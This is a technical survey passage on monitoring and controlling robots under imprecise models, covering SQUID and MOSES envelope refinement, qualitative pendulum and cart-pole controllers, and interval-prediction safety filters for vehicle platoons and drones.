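From 50 readings, least squares estimated the launch speed at 50.28 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.12 m/s, while SQUID gave a range of 35.5 to 60 m/s. Kay and colleagues accept that least squares is better when the formula is exact and has few unknown numbers. SQUID's range is also wider than its own results justify. A peak between 112 and 134 m requires a launch speed between about 46.8 and 51.3 m/s, but SQUID's interval propagation did not produce this narrower range.

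Refutation works better than least squares when the formula is unknown, or when the data cover only a small part of what the system can do. Data from a robot that has only driven slowly contain little information about how it brakes at full speed. Least squares may still return a model that looks precise, while SQUID leaves the untested part of the envelope as wide as it was.

How much the envelope narrows also depends on which sensors are used. In a test with two tanks, one draining into the other, measuring only the lower level did not narrow the envelope for the upper outlet. Measuring both levels and both outflows reduced it to 28% of its original area.

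### Several explanations at once

SQUID assumes that one set of equations holds throughout, but a robot's equations change suddenly when a foot touches the ground, a gripper closes on a bottle, or a part breaks. MIMIC, the monitoring program that Kay and Kuipers used in simplified form for the vacuum chamber, handles such changes by following several models in parallel. Dvorak and Kuipers (1991), in *Process monitoring and diagnosis*, presented MIMIC as an alternative to alarms with fixed thresholds. Kuipers (1997), in *Monitoring with Trackers Based on Semi-Quantitative Models*, says the aim was to avoid accidents like Three Mile Island, where operators fixed on a single explanation.

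Each explanation has its own tracker, a part of the program that records whether one behaviour of one model is still consistent with the readings. In *Monitoring Piecewise Continuous Behaviors by Refining Trackers and their Models* (1999), Rinner and Kuipers based the trackers on SQUID, so that each one also narrows its own model. They relied on a separate diagnosis program to propose possible faults. If that program never proposes the real fault, the readings can at best refute every tracker.

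Rinner and Kuipers give an example with two tanks, in which the inflow to the upper tank suddenly rises from about 25 to at least 60 when the tank's level falls below a limit that is only roughly known. The simulator predicted nine behaviours, and the readings ruled out all but one. The model alone showed only that the change would come after 1.68. Measuring the level and outflow of both tanks narrowed this to between 3.78 and 4.14.

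The remaining uncertainty about timing widens every later prediction. At time 4.14, the upper tank may have been filling quickly for 0.36 time units or may only be starting to. The faster inflow roughly doubles the tank's contents in that time, from 9 to about 18, so the prediction has to cover that whole range. Kay and colleagues found that timing uncertainty also weakens refinement. When the starting time of their two-tank data was uncertain by one time unit, the upper outlet's envelope kept 90% of its area instead of 28%.

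The narrowing in the 1999 example also seems to have gone too far. In the equations that generated the readings, the upper tank starts at 95 and follows a' = 25 − 9√a until it reaches 9. Solving this gives a change time of about 3.63, slightly before the refined interval begins. Rinner and Kuipers drew the curves around their readings to a certainty of 95%, which may be why the interval excludes the true time. When they doubled the variance of the noise, the interval widened to between 2.98 and 4.25, which includes the true time.

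### What a reading outside the envelope proves

Suppose the gauge on the single tank settles at 14 litres instead of 10. The tank then holds at least 13.8 litres, so the outflow is at least 0.8 × 13.8 = 11.04 litres a minute. But the inflow is at most 11, so no model in the enclosure fits this reading.

This proves that some assumption is false, but not which one. The outlet may be partly blocked, or the inflow may be above 11. The gauge may be off by more than 0.2 litres, the level may still be falling slowly, or there may be a second pipe missing from the model. The right response depends on the cause, since widening the outflow curves does not fix a faulty gauge.

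A reading inside the envelope proves even less. If a partial blockage reduces the true outflow to 0.75x, the lower curve is false at every level above zero. But with an inflow of 9, the tank settles at 12 litres, well within the predicted range. The error becomes visible only when the inflow increases to 11 and the level climbs to 14.7. Rinner and Weiss (2004), in *Online Monitoring by Dynamically Refining Imprecise Models*, accept that an imprecise model can never show that a system is free of faults. Readings cannot verify a bounding curve between the levels they cover, and the same problem arises again with the Lipschitz constants used for a damaged aircraft.

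Kay and colleagues measured how large such an error can be. They gave SQUID a two-tank model with an inflow between 22.5 and 27.5 and simulated data from tanks with other inflows. A set of 100 noisy readings refuted the model only when the true inflow was below 15 or above 35. The model allowed the inflow to differ from 25 by up to 10%, but the readings refuted it only when the difference exceeded 40%.

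When the true inflow was between 15 and 18, SQUID greatly narrowed its interval for the inflow, even though the true value had been outside that interval from the start. A shrinking interval can therefore look like a better estimate when it is a sign that the model is about to fail.

### Noise, delay and the time left to react

Any test for a false envelope needs a bound on the sensor noise. SQUID assumes Gaussian noise of known variance. Gaussian noise has no maximum value, so even the true model can fail a test. Kay and colleagues put the certainty of their slope test at 99.9%. That is adequate for a batch of a hundred readings, but a robot running 100 independent tests a second at that level would make a false detection about every ten seconds. Engineers can prevent this by widening the noise band, but the test then takes longer to detect a false envelope.

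When the blocked tank fills from empty with an inflow of 11, the true level is above the upper curve from the start. The gap reaches 0.2 litres after about 1.1 minutes and 0.4 litres after about 1.9 minutes. If the gauge reads 0.2 litres too low, the program cannot prove a violation until the gap is 0.4 litres.

Faults that develop gradually take longer to detect. Kay and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor whose inlet began to warm at time 25. The data clearly contradicted the model only from time 70, when the inlet was 12 degrees too warm. A model of the wrong kind can also fit the data for some time before it is rejected. SQUID accepted 60 readings from a filling tank as the flight of a thrown object. It rejected that model only after 80 readings, because no peak had appeared.

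SQUID also reprocesses all its data whenever new readings arrive, so it was unsuitable for a moving robot. Rinner and Weiss built an online successor, MOSES, and tested it on a real plate with three heating elements. MOSES divides the range of unknown parameters into boxes and simulates the corners of each. It discards a box if the predictions from all its corners lie on the same side of a reading. This test works only if the predicted values rise or fall steadily across the box, which MOSES checks first. The number of corners doubles with each unknown parameter, so the plate's five parameters give 32 corners, and an arm with two unknowns in each of seven joints would give 16,384.

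MOSES did not always detect a fault quickly, even on this slow system. When Rinner and Weiss switched one heater on and off to imitate a fault, MOSES did not detect it from a sensor on another element during the 110.7-second test. Their earlier paper, *Model-based Monitoring of Piecewise Continuous Behaviors using Dynamic Uncertainty Space Partitioning* (2002), reports another source of delay. After the heating was switched, MOSES had to suspend its test for some boxes, in one case for about 400 seconds.

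A robot has much less time. Suppose the cart on the wet floor measures its speed to within 0.05 m/s. It brakes at 1.5 m/s², but the enclosure assumes at least 2, so after t seconds of braking it is 0.5t m/s faster than the enclosure allows. Because the first and latest speed readings can both be off, comparing them can take up to 0.4 s to prove the violation. By then, a cart that began its emergency stop 1.2 m from the wall is 0.32 m away and still moving at 1.4 m/s. To stop in time, it would have to brake at about 3 m/s², twice what the floor allows. Faster detection would not help, because the cart was already too close to stop when it began braking.

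Running the same test earlier, by braking fully for 0.4 s in open space, would reveal the poor grip while the robot still has room to stop, at least for that stretch of floor. The filter would then need a new enclosure, because refuting the old one leaves it with an empty set. Engineers could prepare a wider enclosure in advance, such as 1 to 4 m/s², along with its stopping distance of 2.2 m.

It is safer to start with the wide enclosure and narrow it only after the brakes have performed well. A delay in the data then slows the cart instead of causing a collision. But narrowing combines readings taken at different times, so the narrower enclosure is valid only while the floor, the load and the brakes stay as they were during the test.

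## A pendulum and a cart-pole: safety conditions from signs and monotonic relations

An engineer can use a partial model to find conditions on the controller that ensure every system consistent with the model behaves well, as well as to monitor a system. Many of these conditions concern only signs, so they involve few numbers.

Kuipers and Åström (1994), in *The Composition and Validation of Heterogeneous Control Laws*, did this for a water tank with an adjustable drain. The amount of water x changes at the rate q − u·p(x), where q is the inflow, u is the open area of the drain, and p is an unknown increasing function. A heterogeneous controller applies a different simple law in each operating region. At low levels it keeps the drain closed, around the target level it opens the drain further as the water rises, and at high levels it opens the drain fully. Where two regions overlap, it takes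 a weighted average of the two laws' commands. If both laws move the level in the same direction there, so does every weighted average.

Two conditions on the inflow guarantee that the water settles at a steady level in the middle region. The inflow must lie between the values at which the middle law would hold the water steady at the region's lower and upper edges. It must also be less than u_max·p(c), the flow through the fully open drain at the upper edge c, so this second condition needs a lower bound on p only at c. In the simulated example, u_max was 50 and c was 750 litres, so an inflow of up to 200 litres a minute requires p(750) to be more than 4.

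QSIM listed 3, 34 and 21 possible behaviours for the three laws respectively, and a second program confirmed that the level moved as required in all of them. Since QSIM's list includes every real behaviour, the result also applies to the real tank, provided the model fits the tank. The programs showed when a condition was missing, but the engineers had to work out what it was.

### The damped spring

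A robot arm or leg has momentum, so its model needs a speed as well as a position. Kuipers and Ramamoorthy (2002), in *Qualitative Modeling and Heterogeneous Control of Global System Behavior*, start from a weight on a spring with friction:

x'' + f(x') + g(x) = 0

Here x is the displacement, x' the velocity and x'' the acceleration. In the textbook version, f and g are linear. Kuipers and Ramamoorthy require only that f is increasing and passes through zero, and that g(x) has the same sign as x. The friction then always opposes the motion, and the spring always pulls towards x = 0. Their later papers relax the requirement on f, so that f(x') need only have the same sign as x'.

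Their first lemma states that any motion that stays where these conditions hold ends at rest at x = 0. The main step of the proof uses the energy V, which is x'²/2 plus the integral of g from 0 to x. V changes at the rate −x'·f(x'), which is negative whenever the weight is moving. The weight may stop for an instant at the end of a swing, but the spring then pulls it back and the energy falls again.

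The second lemma reverses the sign of f, so the "friction" pushes the weight in the direction it is moving, and the energy rises whenever the weight moves. The rest point becomes unstable and no motion can repeat, so the weight swings wider and wider until it leaves the region where the model holds. Both lemmas cover all functions with the right signs, even if the functions have not been measured.

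### Balance, Pump and Spin

The pendulum is a weight on a light rod, with a motor at the pivot that is too weak to lift the weight straight up. Let φ be the angle from upright and θ the angle from hanging. The equation of motion is

φ'' = k sin φ − f(φ') − u

where k sin φ is the effect of gravity, f is the unknown friction, and u is the motor's effect, counted as positive when it pushes φ downwards. For a one-metre rod, k is 9.81 in units of 1/s².

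Kuipers and Ramamoorthy divide the states into three regions using the energy s = θ'²/2 − k(1 + cos θ), which is zero when the pendulum is upright at rest and −2k when it hangs at rest.

| Region | Where it applies | Motor law | Sign condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | close to upright and slow | u = g(φ) + h(φ') | g(φ) − k sin φ has the sign of φ, and h(φ') has the sign of φ' |
| Pump | elsewhere, if s < 0 | u = −h(θ') | h(θ') − f(θ') has the sign of θ' |
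| Spin | elsewhere, if s > 0 | u = h(θ') | h(θ') has the sign of θ' |

In Balance, the motor more than cancels gravity, so the pendulum behaves like a damped spring centred on upright. In Pump, the motor more than cancels friction, so by the second lemma the swings grow. In Spin, it adds to the friction and slows the pendulum.

An aggressive Pump law might be expected to throw the pendulum past upright and into Spin, which would slow it back into Pump, and so on forever. The energy equation rules this out:

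s' = −θ'·f(θ') − θ'·u

Under the Pump condition s' is never negative, and under the Spin condition it is never positive, so both laws drive s towards zero. The states with s = 0 form the path of a frictionless pendulum that falls from upright, swings around once and comes to rest upright again. A pendulum held on that path reaches Balance. The motor may chatter between the two laws on the way, but in a simulation, applying no torque within a narrow band removed the chatter and barely changed the motion.

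The resulting transition graph has one arrow from Pump to Balance, one from Spin to Balance, and none out of Balance. It is the same for every friction function and motor law that meets the conditions.

### What a weak motor can hold

The size of Balance depends on the motor's strength, which the sign conditions don't specify. The motor can hold a leaning pendulum only up to the angle φ_max at which u_max = k sin φ_max. A pendulum at rest beyond that angle falls, whatever the controller does. With k = 9.81 and u_max = 3, sin φ_max is 0.306 and φ_max is about 18°.

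For a 1 kg weight on a 1 m rod, u_max = 3 corresponds to a torque of 3 newton-metres. If the weight is really 1.2 kg, the same torque gives u_max = 2.5, and the limit drops to about 15°. The condition has the same form for every load, but the engineer needs an upper bound on the load to use it.

A pendulum that passes upright too fast will also swing beyond the limit. Kuipers and Ramamoorthy find the highest safe speed by setting the kinetic energy at upright equal to the work that g(φ) − k sin φ does as the pendulum swings out to φ_max. For the law g(φ) = 10.81φ, the motor reaches its limit at 0.278 rad, or 16°, and the highest safe speed is 0.29 rad/s. A stiffer law, g(φ) = 15φ, raises the highest safe speed to 0.46 rad/s but reduces the maximum angle to 11°. Applying full torque immediately could stop a pendulum that passes upright at 0.96 rad/s, so the safe regions for both laws are conservative.

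The Balance region in the 2002 paper is an ellipse. This is not quite an invariant set, because a lightly damped pendulum can swing out of an ellipse while losing energy. In 2003, Ramamoorthy and Kuipers replaced the ellipse with a curve of constant energy V.

### Learning inside the conditions

Any motor law that meets the sign conditions and stays within the motor's limits has the guaranteed behaviour, so the designer can choose among such laws by any other measure. Ramamoorthy and Kuipers (2004), in *Controller Synthesis using Qualitative Models and Constraints*, compared such laws on a simulated pendulum, using a cost that combined torque and distance from upright over time. The best straight-line laws had a cost of 514 and a peak command of 23.3, while S-shaped laws under the same conditions had a cost of 481 and a peak command of 12.4.

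They say one could also fit a neural network this way, though they did not. This would be easy in Spin. If the network outputs a positive number and the program multiplies it by the speed, the torque opposes the motion whatever the network has learned, so training cannot make the controller add energy, though it can make it slow or wasteful.

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) applies a similar idea to a controller that is still learning. It starts from a Lyapunov function L, which gives each state an energy-like value that should decrease, and allows the learner only actions that lower L. If every allowed action lowers L by at least Δ, and L is positive outside the goal region, the system reaches the goal within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is taken at the starting state. This holds whatever learning algorithm is used, even if the learner acts at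 random.

Perkins and Barto note that the restriction may exclude better behaviour and that L may be hard to find. They tested the method in simulation, and their pendulum equation has no unknown friction. But the theorem requires L to fall for every possible next state, so it would also apply to a model that gives a set of states containing the next one instead of predicting it exactly.

### The energy equation as a runtime check

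Kuipers and Ramamoorthy use the sign conditions to design a controller. The same conditions could limit a learned controller while it runs. The following example illustrates how, but it is not a published or tested design. It uses the 1 kg weight on a 1 m rod, so u is also the torque in newton-metres.

In Spin, the filter multiplies the measured speed by the proposed torque. If the product is zero or more, the torque does not push the pendulum in the direction it is moving, and the energy falls. This test requires friction to oppose the motion, but it doesn't depend on how large the friction is. The sign of the speed is easy to measure because a pendulum with s > 0 never stops turning.

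This check can be turned into a control barrier function that keeps the energy below some limit E. Let h = E − s. The barrier condition becomes

θ'·u + θ'·f(θ') ≥ −α(E − s)

The friction term is never negative, so the filter can leave it out and require θ'·u ≥ −α(E − s). If E = 5, s = 3, α(h) = h and the speed is 6 rad/s, the learned controller may brake as hard as the motor allows, but may apply at most 0.33 newton-metres in the direction of motion. Switching the motor off always satisfies this condition, so a safe command exists even when the motor is weak.

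Pump needs more knowledge, namely an upper envelope on f, because the energy rises only if the torque acts along the motion and is larger than the friction. Suppose the friction is between 0.1 and 0.3 times the speed. At 4 rad/s, it could be as much as 1.2, so the filter must require at least that much torque. The greatest speed in Pump is about 6.3 rad/s, where the required torque is 1.9, well within the motor's limit of 3. If the upper curve were 0.5 times the speed, the required torque there would be 3.1, which is more than the motor can supply.

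For a pendulum, the Pump check guards only against a lack of progress, since a pendulum that gains no energy just keeps hanging. A walking robot that fails to gain energy could fall, because it has to swing a leg forward in time.

In Balance, the engineer first chooses a spring law g that the motor can deliver throughout the region. The energy V then cannot rise as long as u − g(φ) is zero or has the same sign as φ'. If g(φ) = 10.81φ and the pendulum is leaning by 0.1 rad and falling at 0.2 rad/s, the filter passes any torque from 1.08 to 3. If the learned controller proposes less, the filter applies the backup controller, g(φ).

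The argument assumes that the check runs continuously, but a real filter runs in steps. If the same pendulum is returning to upright at 0.2 rad/s, a torque of −3 passes the check because it opposes the motion. But if the motor holds that torque for 0.15 s, the pendulum reverses and is then moving away from upright at 0.4 rad/s, faster than the region allows. The filter must run often enough to prevent this, or leave a margin for the time between checks.

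It also needs k to compute s. An error of 0.1 in k can change s by up to 0.2, so E needs a margin for this as well. Knowing the sign of the friction is enough to guarantee that braking reduces the energy only if no other force acts on the pendulum. If a draught can apply a torque of up to 0.2 newton-metres, braking torques below 0.2 no longer guarantee this, and the filter needs a numerical bound on the draught.

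### A cart-pole on a real track

*Qualitative Heterogeneous Control of Higher Order Systems* (Ramamoorthy and Kuipers, 2003) extends the method to a physical cart-pole, in which a pole swings freely from a cart on a short track. The motor moves only the cart. The controller has to swing the pole up and balance it, bring the cart to the centre of the track, and keep the cart away from the ends.

Ramamoorthy and Kuipers treated the cart-pole as two pendulum-like problems, one faster than the other. The pole has the same three regions as the pendulum, and a weaker, slower spring law acts on the cart. In the Pump and Spin regions, the cart's term must be too small to change the sign of the energy's rate of change.

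The controller brought the physical system very close to the target, with the pole upright and the cart at the centre. A user then hit the pole, changing its speed by 30 rad/s (almost five turns a second). The controller switched to Spin, followed the boundary between Spin and Pump, and returned to Balance. Ramamoorthy and Kuipers say that a standard linear controller tends to lose control after such a blow, or to drive the cart into the end of the track. As evidence, they plot individual runs, but they don't report the number of trials or failures.

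The cart-pole never came completely to rest but kept moving in a small repeating loop, or limit cycle. Ramamoorthy and Kuipers attribute this to effects such as static friction, the extra force needed to start something moving. Their lemmas assume that friction shrinks smoothly to zero as the speed does, which static friction does not do. Static friction neither adds energy to a moving pole nor removes it, so the argument for Spin still holds, but the proof that the pole settles exactly upright fails. The pole can stick at a slight lean, and the controller then responds with a constant acceleration that sends the cart down the track.

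Their remedy has two parts. When the cart and pole are at rest, a Startup law accelerates the cart at a constant rate for a fixed time, long enough to swing the pole free. Near upright, the controller aims for a small limit cycle instead of a standstill, so the pole keeps rocking and does not stick. It pushes the pole along within a narrow angle and damps it outside that angle, as in a Liénard oscillator, a standard model with one stable limit cycle. The angle must be small enough that the motor adds no more energy inside it than the damping removes outside. The plots of this second part come from a simulation, so the hardware experiment shows the sticking problem but does not show that the limit cycle fixes it.

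To keep the cart on the track, Ramamoorthy and Kuipers propose a spring that stiffens without limit towards the ends. The acceleration it produces is proportional to tanh⁻¹(x/x_m), where x_m is the distance from the centre to either end. In theory the cart never reaches either end, but they point out that the motor saturates, meaning that it can push no harder than its maximum.

Suppose x_m is 0.5 m, the spring requires an acceleration of tanh⁻¹(x/x_m) m/s², and the motor can deliver 2 m/s². The spring reaches this limit 1.8 cm from the end of the track. From there, full braking can stop the cart in time only if it is moving slower than 0.27 m/s. Ramamoorthy and Kuipers suggest shrinking Balance and capping the damping in Spin, so that the cart never needs more acceleration than the motor can deliver. This amounts to the stopping-distance calculation for the cart and the wall, except that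 the pole may also need the motor's acceleration at the same moment.

The paper's equations for Balance reveal a second problem, which a stronger motor would not solve. The system can settle only if the product of its four eigenvalues, which describe how fast small disturbances grow or die away, is positive. For the linear model, the product is −k·d₁, where d₁ is the stiffness of the cart's spring. This is negative for any spring that pulls the cart towards the centre. The physical reason is that to return from the right-hand end with a balanced pole, the cart must first move further right, so that the pole leans left, and then follow the pole, but close to the end it has no room to move further right.

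Ramamoorthy and Kuipers say that the signs may need adjusting for a particular machine, and that the designer must check the combined system. A filter built from sign conditions needs the same check, because the pole's law and the cart's law can each satisfy the first lemma but let the pole fall when combined.

### Qualitative models in robot learning

Later researchers have used qualitative models mainly to help robots learn from fewer trials. Wiley, Sammut and Bratko (2014), in *Qualitative Planning with Quantitative Constraints for Online Learning of Robotic Behaviours*, use a symbolic planner to find an approximate solution, which then limits a numerical optimiser's search. Šoberl and Žabkar (2023), in *Qualitatively Constrained Control Policy Learning*, describe similar work in which a two-legged robot learned to walk and a tracked vehicle learned to climb stairs.

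A robot can also learn the qualitative model from its own data. In *Learning to Control a Quadcopter Qualitatively* (2020), a drone learns one by trying out motor commands, then uses it to plan a collision-free path. In *Unified approach to qualitative motion planning in dynamic environments*, Šoberl and Bratko choose each action directly from a qualitative model while the robot moves. Their 2025 paper, *Qualitative Control Learning Can Be Much Faster than Reinforcement Learning*, reports that their method needed at least two orders of magnitude fewer samples on the cart-pole than the usual reinforcement learning methods.

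All of this work uses the qualitative model to guide training or to choose actions directly, never as a runtime limit on a separately trained controller. There seems to be no published example of such a limit. The closest is a term in Šoberl and Žabkar's method that grows without bound as a variable approaches a forbidden value. However, the planner uses this term only to rank its own actions, and Šoberl and Žabkar left it out of their experiment.

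A model learned for planning would also need changes before it could serve as a safety limit. Šoberl and Žabkar let the planner use a transition between two qualitative states only if the robot has already made it. In their example, a robot drives up a hill, and QSIM would list reaching the top as possible even though the hill may be too steep. Leaving out unobserved transitions removes such spurious plans and speeds up the search, but it also gives up QSIM's coverage guarantee. If the model lacks a real transition, a planner may miss a good route, but a safety filter may approve a command that leads to a collision.

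## A vehicle platoon: interval prediction inside a safety filter

Kay and Kuipers used their bounding equations to monitor a vacuum chamber. A safety filter can solve similar equations in every cycle to predict where the robot could end up if the backup controller took over now. In *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020), Abate and Coogan designed such a filter and simulated it on a platoon of three vehicles.

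A standard barrier filter keeps the robot inside an invariant set found in advance. Large invariant sets are hard to find, but a small one is often easy to find near a resting point. There, many robots under a simple controller behave like a damped spring, and an energy-like function marks out a region that they never leave. Confining the robot to that region would keep it safe but leave it able to do very little. Abate and Coogan's filter therefore lets the robot leave the region as long as the backup controller is certain to bring it back within a fixed time.

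### A small region and a guaranteed return

The method needs a backup controller, a backup region where h(x) ≥ 0, and a return time T. The region must be bounded and contain no unsafe state, and the backup controller must keep the robot inside it for every disturbance in the assumed set. The function h must also be concave.

Suppose one vehicle follows another and x is the error in the gap between them, in metres. The controller commands the rate u at which the error changes, and slipping tyres add an unknown w between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s, so x' = u + w. An error of 3 m or more in either direction is unsafe. The backup controller is u = −x, and the backup region contains all errors up to 1 m in either direction, so h = 1 − x². At an error of 1 m, the backup controller reduces the error at a rate of at least 0.9 m/s, which keeps it in the region.

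While the backup runs, the error follows x' = −x + w. Even with the worst w, an error of up to 2.55 m shrinks to 1 m within one second. With T = 1 s, the filter can therefore allow errors of up to 2.55 m instead of 1 m.

Too long a return time T can make the filter accept unsafe states. With T = 2 s, it would count errors of up to 6.75 m as recoverable, although any error above 3 m is unsafe. The filter checks that the robot gets back to the region, but not which states it passes through on the way. The engineers must therefore show in advance that every state with a guaranteed return within T is safe.

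### Two copies of the state

With one variable, the bounds on x take a line of algebra. For a robot with many variables, Abate and Coogan use a decomposition function. Let x' = F(x, w) be the dynamics under the backup controller, where x now stands for the whole list of state variables and w for the disturbances. A decomposition function d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) takes two copies of the state and two of the disturbance, and meets three conditions:

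- If the two copies are equal, d gives the true rate F(x, w).
- The rate of variable i never falls when a disturbance or any *other* variable rises in the first copy.
- The rate of variable i never rises when anything in the second copy rises.

A system with such a function is mixed monotone. The function leads directly to the embedding system, a pair of equations for a lower and an upper bound:

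x_lo' = d(x_lo, w_lo, x_hi, w_hi)

x_hi' = d(x_hi, w_hi, x_lo, w_lo)

For n state variables, these are 2n ordinary differential equations with no unknowns. If both bounds start at the measured state, one simulation gives, for every later time, a box that contains the true state under any disturbance within its limits. Abate and Coogan take this theorem from their *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems* (2020), which also uses the embedding system to find invariant sets. A box is invariant if none of its lower bounds is falling and none of its upper bounds is rising.

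The embedding system closely resembles the extremal system of Kay and Kuipers. Both simulate a lower and an upper bound that depend on each other, and the word "other" in the second condition has the same effect as Kay and Kuipers's rule for a variable that appears in its own equation. In the two-tank example, the outflow from a tank can be written as (1 + w)x, with w between −0.2 and 0.2, and the inflow can be treated as a second disturbance. A decomposition function for tank B is then (1 + w)A − (1 + ŵ)B, and the embedding system has exactly the same four equations as before. This link is inferred from the equations and is not stated in the papers. Both methods appear to rest on the kind of comparison theorem that Max Müller and Erich Kamke proved around 1930.

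The methods require different knowledge. Kay and Kuipers need only two curves that bound an unknown function, and their table produces the bounds mechanically. Abate and Coogan start from a formula with bounded unknowns in it. This lets them rely on a proof that every such system has a decomposition function, and that one of these functions gives tighter boxes than all the others. That function is often hard to write down, so engineers usually use one that gives looser boxes.

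### One filter step

Suppose the gap error is 2 m and the learned controller proposes to let it grow at 1 m/s.

The filter first simulates the embedding system under the backup controller. After one second, the error would lie between 0.67 and 0.80 m. The filter then evaluates h at the corners of this box. Because h is concave, its lowest value over the box is at a corner, here 1 − 0.80² ≈ 0.36. The filter repeats this for earlier moments and takes the largest of these minimums as Ψ. Here the largest comes from the last moment, so Ψ is 0.36. A positive Ψ means the entire box is inside the backup region at some moment, so the return is guaranteed.

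Next, the filter works out how Ψ depends on the present state. Each extra metre of error now would lower Ψ by 0.59. The filter uses Ψ as the barrier function and requires, with α(Ψ) = Ψ,

−0.59 (u + w) ≥ −0.36 for w = −0.1 and w = 0.1.

The stricter case is w = 0.1, which gives u ≤ 0.52. The filter therefore replaces the proposed 1 m/s with 0.52 m/s.

At the limit of 2.55 m, Ψ is zero and the condition becomes u ≤ −0.1. The backup controller would command −2.55 m/s there, but the filter requires only that the error not grow. The learned controller can therefore keep the system well outside the backup region indefinitely.

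With several variables, the corner that gives the lowest h can change suddenly, and Ψ has no well-defined slope where that happens. Abate and Coogan replace the minimum with a smooth approximation that is always slightly below the true minimum. Very close to the limit, the approximation can leave no command that satisfies the condition. The filter then applies the backup controller, which is safe because Ψ is still positive.

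Abate and Coogan prove that a robot starting in the backup region never enters an unsafe state, whatever the main controller proposes. Their theorem requires the proposed command to change at a limited rate as the state changes. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but a model that outputs chunks of commands may jump from one chunk to the next, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

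### Three vehicles in a simulation

The platoon's five state variables are the speeds of the three vehicles and the two distances between neighbours. Friction slows each vehicle in proportion to its speed, and an unknown acceleration between −0.1 and 0.1 acts on each. A distance of 8 or more is unsafe. Abate and Coogan ignored collisions, so the vehicles may pass through one another and the filter only has to prevent the platoon from spreading out.

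The backup controller acts like two springs that pull neighbouring vehicles together, with a force that levels off at large distances. To find the backup region, Abate and Coogan built a linear approximation of the system near its resting point, derived an energy-like function for that approximation, and checked that the region also works for the full equations. The return time is one second.

Two fixed sine waves replaced the learned controller. During a four-second run, the platoon left the backup region, but every state it reached had a guaranteed return within one second. Each optimisation took 0.54 s on average, while the time step was 0.01 s, so the program was 54 times too slow for a real vehicle. It used CVX, a general-purpose MATLAB package, and later versions of the program were much faster.

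### How a box grows around a rotation

The embedding system shares the main weakness of the extremal system, whose bounds spread apart on Kay's frictionless oscillator, x' = v and v' = −x. If X is the width of the position interval and V the width of the velocity interval, then X' = V and V' = X. If the position is uncertain by 1 cm at the start and the velocity is exact, then X = cosh t centimetres, and the predicted position interval is 74 cm wide after five seconds. The true uncertainty in position is |cos t| cm, which is 0.28 cm after five seconds and never exceeds 1 cm.

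In a plot of velocity against position, the possible states form a short line that rotates about the origin without getting longer. When the line is tilted, an axis-aligned box around it has corners that no real motion reaches. The embedding equations include these corners among the possible states, rotate them too, and enclose the result in a larger box. Specialists in interval computation call this the wrapping effect.

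In most mechanical systems, position x changes at the rate v, and a spring, gravity or a position controller changes v in the direction opposite to the displacement. With stiffness k and damping b, the dynamics are x' = v and v' = −kx − bv, but the interval widths X and V follow X' = V and V' = kX − bV, where the restoring term has the opposite sign. The box around a damped spring therefore grows in the same way that a pendulum falls from upright, and it grows faster when the spring is stiffer. For a springy leg that bounces twice a second, predicting 0.1 s ahead roughly doubles the uncertainty in position, but predicting one second ahead multiplies it by about 140,000.

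### Damping, coordinates, shapes and restarts

One remedy is a backup controller with more damping. The table shows the effect for k = 1 and, as before, an initial uncertainty of 1 cm in position and none in velocity.

| Damping b | Computed width after 5 s | True width after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 cm | 0.28 cm |
| 1 | 16 cm | 0.07 cm |
| 2 | 6.8 cm | 0.04 cm |
| 10 | 1.6 cm | 0.61 cm |

Damping slows the growth but never stops it, because the equations for the widths have a growing solution for every b. Very heavy damping also makes the backup slow. With b = 10, the spring covers less than half the distance back in five seconds, so the filter would need a longer look-ahead, during which the box would keep growing.

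The platoon has both springs and friction. For small deviations, its box eventually grows by a factor of 3.7 every second, while the differences between real trajectories shrink by about 40% a second. If the prediction starts from an exact measurement near the resting point, the interval for each distance is about 0.18 wide after one second and 1.0 after two. With a return time of one second, this growth was harmless.

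Changing the coordinates can remove the growth. For k = 2 and b = 3, let p = 2x + v and q = x + v. The equations become p' = −p and q' = −2q, so p and q evolve independently. Their intervals shrink by 63% and 86% a second, whereas a box in x and v would eventually grow by 75% a second. The box in p and q is a parallelogram when plotted in x and v. This works because the motion dies away without oscillating. If the system oscillates, no fixed linear change of coordinates stops the growth unless the oscillation's decay rate is at least its angular frequency.

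A filter can also combine shapes. In *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2021) intersected an upright box with one turned 45 degrees to form an octagon. Other researchers use zonotopes, shapes with pairs of parallel faces, or Taylor models, which enclose a motion between polynomials. *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025) cites work on both. These shapes follow a rotation more closely than a box but take more computation.

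The platoon's filter restarts from a new measurement in every cycle. This also helps, but each new prediction still has to cover the whole return time. If the return takes one second, the oscillator's 1 cm grows only to 1.5 cm.

### Doing without the look-ahead

The 2021 method avoids growth over time by evaluating the embedding system's rates only at the present moment instead of simulating the system. The filter then chooses a command that keeps the state from crossing any face of the safe set. This takes one linear condition per face, however many disturbances there are. The original filter needed a condition for every corner of the disturbance set, and the number of corners doubles with each added disturbance.

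The method also handles uncertain measurements. A sensor program supplies a set that contains the true state, and the filter's command must work for every state in both that set and the safe set. In a simulation, the true state stayed inside the octagon, although the measured set sometimes extended beyond it. Each optimisation took 0.0029 s on a 2017 laptop, less than the 0.005 s time step.

Without the look-ahead, however, the engineers must again find the whole safe set in advance. The simulated example was also easier than most robots, since it had only two variables and a separate command acted directly on each. A motor directly changes a robot's velocity but not its position. If the safe set were a box of allowed positions and velocities, a robot at the highest allowed position with a positive velocity would leave it at the next instant, whatever the motor did. The safe set for a mechanical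 robot therefore needs slanted or curved sides, like the stopping curve s = v²/4 for the cart.

### Two drones in flight

Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, kept the look-ahead and made it fast enough to use in flight. They used two 700-gram quadrotors that moved in one vertical plane. The model has eight state variables: two velocities and a roll angle for each drone, and the horizontal and vertical distances between them.

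A look-ahead is useful for drones because an ordinary barrier on distance fails when they hover. A hovering drone must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so no command immediately affects its sideways acceleration. Simulating the backup controller for a second gives the drone time to tilt, so the prediction includes the command's effect.

The backup controller acts like springs and dampers that pull the drones towards a separation of one metre horizontally and one metre vertically. The best moment in the look-ahead changes little from one cycle to the next, so the program checks only nine moments, most of them close to the previous best. To find the slope of Ψ, the program solves one additional set of differential equations instead of running the repeated simulations that Abate and Coogan suggested.

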